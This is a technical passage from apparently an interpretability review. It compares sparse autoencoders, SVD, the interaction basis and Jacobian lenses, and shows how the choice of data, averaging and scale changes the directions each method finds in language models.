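Unlike an SVD, an SAE can learn different entries in each training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 entries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of entries matched across random seeds. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the z's were more stable than TopK SAEs. This may be why Braun and colleagues, who used that penalty, found that their ordinary SAEs learned similar entries.

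Delisle and Tan show how TopK can leave undetermined which entries a dictionary uses. A dictionary can write (6, 0) exactly with one entry along (1, 0) with a value of 6, or with entries along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with values of 5 each. A penalty on the sum of the values favors the first, since 6 is less than 10, but TopK allows either if k is at least 2. Deleting one entry from the pair also leaves an unwanted 4 units along the second axis, which the deleted entry had cancelled. That entry then looks very important to the model, although the damage comes mainly from breaking the cancellation.

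This happens in practice along the dominant principal component. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 entries whose deletion most increased the loss had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. Selecting SAE entries by their downstream effect can therefore favour entries specific to one training run. Adding a penalty on the values raised the share of top entries with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

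Entries that don't recur across seeds may still contain repeatable information. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that these entries concentrate in subspaces that do recur, so different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace. SVD has the same ambiguity when singular values are equal, but there the equal values reveal it.

These methods also lack a closed-form solution. Jacobian SAEs have an exact formula for J, but only training can find the dictionaries. Researchers must choose the dictionary's size, the number of active entries and the weight of each term in the objective. The best λ was about 1 for Pythia-70M and 0.5 for Pythia-410M, and too large a β made gradient SAEs worse. In shaped SAEs, SVD determines the live space uniquely if the 1,536th and 1,537th singular values differ, but the entries inside that space still come from training.

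## How the choice of inputs, averaging and scale changes the basis

A basis with a closed-form solution avoids the settings that dictionary training needs, but a researcher still has to choose where in the network to measure the effect of a change, which inputs to use and how to combine them. The researcher also has to choose a common measure for the sizes of changes, both in the layer and at the output.

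The last column of the table shows whether the directions stay the same when we replace the layer's f with Rf, for any invertible matrix R, and adjust the later weights to compensate.

| Method | Where the effect counts | Data | How inputs are combined | Size of a step | Size of the effect | Survives a linear change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of a weight matrix | Output of that matrix | None | – | Length | Length | Rotation only |
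| Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer | The layer's output along u | None, apart from choosing u | – | Length | Change along u | Rotation only |
| Interaction basis | Final layer | Activations, Jacobians | Average of JᵀJ | Relative to G | Squared distance | Yes |
| Local interaction basis | Next layer | Activations, Jacobians | Average of JᵀJ | Relative to the variance | Squared distance in the next layer's new coordinates | Yes, except at the last layer |
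| Jacobian lens vectors | Last or second-to-last layer, then the unembedding | Jacobians | Average of J | Length, for writing only | One token's score | Reading: yes. Writing: rotation only |
| Singular vectors of W_U J̄ | As for lens vectors | Jacobians | Average of J | Length | Sum of squared score changes | Rotation only |
| Single-input sensitivity, M_h | Predicted probabilities | One Jacobian | – | Length | KL divergence | Rotation only |

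The interaction basis stays the same under a change of coordinates because G and M change in compensating ways, as shown earlier. Length is an arbitrary measure when activations vary far more along some coordinates than others, so invariance to rotation alone may not be enough, even though a standard transformer permits rotations of its residual stream but little stretching.

The average of JᵀJ has a longer history in statistics and engineering, where the space spanned by its leading eigenvectors is called an active subspace. Engineers use it to find the few combinations of inputs that control a simulation's output. They specify the probability distribution of the inputs as part of the problem and usually rescale the inputs first. Researchers working on language models can easily choose a distribution and a scale without noticing.

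### Squaring before or after averaging

Write each Jacobian as J = J̄ + D, where J̄ is the average and D is the deviation for one input. Then

JᵀJ = J̄ᵀJ̄ + J̄ᵀD + DᵀJ̄ + DᵀD.

D averages to zero, so the two middle terms disappear from the average:

M = J̄ᵀJ̄ + average of DᵀD.

The last term is the covariance of the Jacobian's rows, summed over the outputs. For a unit vector v, the equation becomes

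average of ‖Jv‖² = ‖J̄v‖² + average of ‖Dv‖².

A direction with a large average effect always has a large sensitivity, but a direction can have a large sensitivity and no average effect.

For example, let J = (s, 0.5), where s is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. The average is J̄ = (0, 0.5), so

J̄ᵀJ̄ = diag(0, 0.25), M = diag(1, 0.25).

The averaged Jacobian ignores the first axis, while the sensitivity matrix ranks it first. The difference between them, diag(1, 0), is the covariance.

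The averaged Jacobian is useful for predicting the effect of adding the same vector to every text, while the sensitivity matrix is useful for deciding which coordinates to keep. If the two coordinates have the same average square, setting the first to zero causes four times as much squared error as setting the second to zero, because the sign of s doesn't affect the squared error.

This distinction is harder to see in a small sample. When J̄ is estimated from n independent texts, the expected square of the estimate is J̄ᵀJ̄ plus the covariance divided by n. In the example, four texts would give both axes an expected value of 0.25. According to *U-Space* (2026), the suggested number of prompts in the reference implementation of the Jacobian lens is about 100. With 100 prompts, the expected value for the first axis would fall to 0.01.

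### Consistency across tokens and contexts

Cancellation is usually partial. To measure it, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the average effect of a unit step along v into three factors:

‖J̄v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

Here a is the average length of the response over all contexts and later tokens. Averaging over later tokens leaves a fraction ρ_τ of that length, and then averaging over contexts leaves a fraction ρ_c of what remains. Both fractions are 1 if every response is identical. In the example above, the first axis has a = 1 and ρ_c = 0, while the second has a = 0.5 and ρ_c = 1.

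One test of the formula used artificial sequences produced by three independent hidden states, with both the best possible predictor and small two-layer transformers as models. In one version, each state had two possible values, and a key in the previous token determined whether the sequence displayed the true value or the opposite. A key that inverts the value half the time works like s. The keys for the three states had averages of 0, 0.75 and 1, and in both kinds of model the averaged Jacobian ranked the states in the expected order, most consistent first.

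In the transformers, the state with an average key of 0 still had a ρ_c well above zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to extract information that doesn't depend on context. A transformer may also have undone some of the inversion before the layer where they measured the effect, after which the key would no longer matter.

Averaging over later tokens favours slow effects in a similar way. If a step raises a score at the next token, lowers it at the one after and keeps alternating, its average effect is about zero. Ostrow and colleagues propose multiplying the effect τ tokens later by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω to 0 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to π reverses the sign of every second effect, so alternating effects add up. On the artificial task, each ω favoured the hidden states that changed at a matching speed. The same adjustment might reveal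 directions for syntax, which changes from word to word, but this would need testing on a language model.

They also compared singular values in four open language models, and those of the mean Jacobian J̄ differed visibly from those of Jacobians for single inputs. This is a reason not to treat J̄ as a typical Jacobian, although we would expect a difference because the individual Jacobians partly cancel when averaged, and the comparison covers only gains, not directions.

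### A neuron that the data never switch on

Suppose later layers compute

y = ReLU(3a − 6) + b

from a layer with coordinates a and b. If a is below 2, the neuron is off and the gradient is (0, 1). If a is above 2, the gradient is (3, 1). When a share q of the inputs has a above 2, the two averages are

J̄ = (3q, 1), M = [[9q, 3q], [3q, 1]].

The table gives the angle between the b axis and the top direction of each.

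| Inputs with a above 2 | Averaged Jacobian | Sensitivity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 0° |
| 1% | 1.7° | 1.9° |
| 10% | 16.7° | 40.3° |
| 50% | 56.3° | 69.7° |
| 100% | 71.6° | 71.6° |

With 10% of inputs above the threshold, the two directions are about 24 degrees apart, because squaring gives more weight to large gradients. The interaction basis would also change because G depends on a, which differs between the two kinds of data.

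A researcher whose inputs all have *a* below 2 would conclude that later layers ignore *a*, which is correct for those inputs but not for others. The neuron's weight of 3 shows the dependence on *a* without any data, but not how rarely the neuron is on.

### Broad, narrow and rare inputs

Averaging over broad data shrinks the measured influence of directions that matter in only a few texts. Suppose one direction changes the output by 1 per unit step in every text, and another has an effect in only one text in 10,000. To rank equally with the first, the second direction must have an effect of 100 in that text under the sensitivity matrix, or 10,000 under the averaged Jacobian. In a narrower collection where one text in ten shows the effect, the required sizes fall to about 3 and 10, respectively.

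Narrow data make it easier to find directions for a particular task or a rare kind of request. But the same directions may do something else in ordinary text, which can't be seen from narrow data alone. No collection is best for every purpose, because the choice depends partly on which behaviour needs explaining.

Researchers can avoid committing to one mixture. J̄ and M are both averages, so it is possible to compute them once for each collection and combine them later with any weights. If a share p of the data comes from collection A, then

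J̄ = pJ̄_A + (1 − p)J̄_B,

and M combines in the same way. Only the final decomposition has to be repeated. Comparing the separate results with the mixture would also show which directions depend on a single collection.

### Lenses computed from different languages

There are few direct tests of how changing the data affects these methods. The clearest is in *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which computed Jacobian lenses from texts in different languages and applied them to identical activations. Each lens used 100 web texts, and the paper compared the highest-ranked tokens for 80 prompts at four layers. The ranges cover the four layers.

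| Model | Texts for the two lenses | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 64–100% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two English sets | 1–8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two Chinese sets | 2–10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 51–80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 29–80% |

The comparison within each language shows that sampling error explains little of the difference in Ministral. In Qwen, the rates of disagreement were similar with 100 and 300 texts. Only adding more prompts of the same kind, as earlier checks of the Jacobian lens did, would have missed this dependence.

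For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked the Chinese name for London first. Averaging should produce this difference: if an activation represents the city, moving along it probably makes the English name more likely in English text and the Chinese name more likely in Chinese text, and each average keeps the effect common in its own data.

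The result weakens one inference from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which took English tokens in the readout for a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English. On 39 of the 80 prompts in Qwen, the readout was mainly in Latin script with the English lens and mainly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens, so the language of the readout can come from the texts used to make the lens.

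The English and Chinese lenses still have much in common. He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding and used its features to break down each top token's score. Even when the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral, as one would hope for a word and its translation. Over all prompts and layers, the full sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for two lenses in the same language and below 0.10 for different concepts.

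These comparisons of readouts don't show how far a given token's lens vector moves, or whether swaps along English lens vectors work less well in Chinese text. The second question matters more for deciding whether the model uses the directions, and He and colleagues' lenses would be enough to test it.

Evidence from image-and-text models also suggests a partly shared map. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) estimates separate Jacobians for colours, materials, shapes, activities and object names. Each Jacobian distinguished concepts in every other domain well above chance, but accuracy for activities and object names fell by up to 28 percentage points when another domain's Jacobian was used. A gap remained when the objects were the same and only the prompt differed, so the prompt's wording is also part of the input distribution.

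### Repeating the calculation on separate data

A simple check is to divide the data in two, compute a basis from each half and keep only the directions that appear in both. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, applied this check to a transformer trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event as 256 numbers, and a small output network, or head, estimates the neutrino's direction from them. They averaged JᵀJ over 8,000 events and computed the eigenvectors of the average.

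The leading axis moved by 5.6 degrees between the two sets of events, whereas two random directions in 256 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The axis from the first set also accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity in the second, so it is not a sampling accident.

For the median event, however, the same axis accounted for 0% of that event's own sensitivity, and the mean share was 14.9%. The head barely responds to small changes for most events, and a minority with large gradients dominates the total. If 99 inputs contribute 0.01 each and another contributes 100, that one input supplies 99% of M. Reporting the median share alongside the total would show this imbalance. Dividing each JᵀJ by its trace before averaging would give every input the same weight, but would also amplify inputs to which the head hardly responds.

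Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head to predict the error in the estimated direction from the same 256 numbers. Its leading axis moved by 0.4 degrees between the sets and accounted for 78% of the total sensitivity and 77% of the median event's. This axis aligned best with a probe for the size of the error, whereas the first head's axis matched no physical quantity they tested. Removing a feature for bright, clean events changed the first head's error by just 0.03 degrees but raised the second head's predicted error by roughly a third. Both heads used the same activations, so these differences came from the choice of output.

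An axis can therefore be stable without being interpretable. The first head's axis recurred on new events, and moving activations along it changed the estimated direction, but the researchers could not say what the axis represented.

They also standardised the activations before computing M, which affects the result. Standardising usually means dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation. That removes the effect of stretching individual coordinates but makes the result depend on how the axes are rotated. Suppose two coordinates both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Standardising leaves them unchanged, so the variance stays at 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, standardising makes those two variances equal. Whitening, as in the interaction basis, gives the same coordinates either way, up to a rotation that the next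 step removes.

Replication on a random half of the data tests for sampling error but not for a change in distribution, because both halves come from the same source. In the ReLU example, two samples with a below 2 would agree perfectly. A stronger test would use halves that differ in a known way, as the English and Chinese lenses do. This would be practical for many models, since He and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one GPU to compute a lens from 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B.

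### Training data in the weights

The SVD of a weight matrix uses no inputs, but the training data has already shaped the weights. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for this influence in BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. They used random matrix theory, which predicts how the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers spread out. Values outside the predicted range are a sign of learning.

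One study matched each right singular vector with the most similar eigenvector of the covariance of the activations that the matrix receives. The overlap was large mainly for vectors whose singular values fell outside the range expected of a random matrix. In one BERT matrix with 768 input dimensions, it exceeded 0.5, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. Two vectors with an overlap of 0.5 are still 60 degrees apart, so SVD of the weights and PCA of the activations are related but far from interchangeable.

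In Pythia, there was no overlap at the start of training. After 1,000 updates, the directions with the highest gains had begun to align with the activations, while those with the lowest gains aligned much later. The matrices that write an attention layer's output mostly stayed close to random.

Surprisingly, the smallest singular values in several MLP matrices also fell outside the random range, and their vectors overlapped with the activations. When Staats and colleagues deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from Pythia's MLPs, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting some of the middle tenths. The later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that, after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

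A direction with low gain can still matter if the activations vary strongly along it. Training may even have lowered the gain to limit the effect of a large coordinate. Ranking singular vectors by gain, as in the token lists for GPT-2, would put such a direction near the bottom.

Gradient descent is one reason weights and activations align. Each update to W is a sum of terms kxᵀ, where x is an activation vector and k depends on the error. If v is perpendicular to every x in training, Wv keeps its random starting value. The Jacobian from the layer to the output is BW, where B is the Jacobian of everything after W, so the rows of BW are combinations of the rows of W. Apart from what remains of the random start, the rows of BW therefore lie in the span of the training activations.

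Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) make this argument in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* and test it in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. During training, a relatively small number of principal components of the activations came to account for much of the Jacobian's variance. They also trained networks using gradients estimated from random perturbations, and accuracy was higher when they restricted the perturbations to the leading components than when they perturbed in every direction.

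The alignment is only approximate. Capturing the Jacobian took substantially more components than capturing the activations, and components with little activation variance accounted for a much larger share of the Jacobian's variance. PCA may therefore find roughly the right subspace but rank the directions in it badly. If transformers behave the same way, this could partly explain why PCA and the local interaction basis found almost the same leading directions in GPT-2-small.

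### Whether weight decay removes unused directions

A direction that never varies in the training data might vary in new data, and the weights that read it would then affect the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, reduces this risk. The weights that read this direction don't help lower the loss, so nothing counteracts the shrinking, and the direction should not affect the trained network's output even when it does vary.

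If v is unused, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay rate λ multiplies Wv by 1 − ηλ, so about e^(−ηλT) of it remains after T steps. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, 74% of the original gain remains after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. The argument therefore depends on long training, and a learning rate that falls over time slows the shrinking.

Adam complicates the argument because it rescales the update to each weight separately. Suppose the activations always lie along (3, 1), so that (1, −3) is unused. The gradient for a neuron's weights also lies along (3, 1) and has no component along the unused direction. Adam enlarges the smaller entry, which moves the update closer to (1, 1), whose dot product with (1, −3) is −2. The update now changes the weights along the unused direction, and decay has to counteract those changes. The same rescaling weakens the claim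 that updates stay within the space of past activations.

The results on small singular values are hard to explain if decay is the main cause of low gains. In that case, activations should hardly vary along the directions with the lowest gains, and deleting those directions should do little harm. But deleting them did noticeable harm in Pythia's MLPs. The overlaps can't show whether these directions have low variance, because Staats and colleagues took the best match among all the eigenvectors, whether their variance was high or low. Some low gains may come from decay and others from learning.

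The argument, if it holds, applies only to directions that were unused throughout training. A researcher who computes G from a few hundred texts may find directions that have no variance in those texts but that the model used often in the rest of its training data. Weight decay would not have removed the weights that respond to them. One could test the argument by training the same small transformer with and without weight decay and comparing the gains along the activation directions with the least variance over the full training set.
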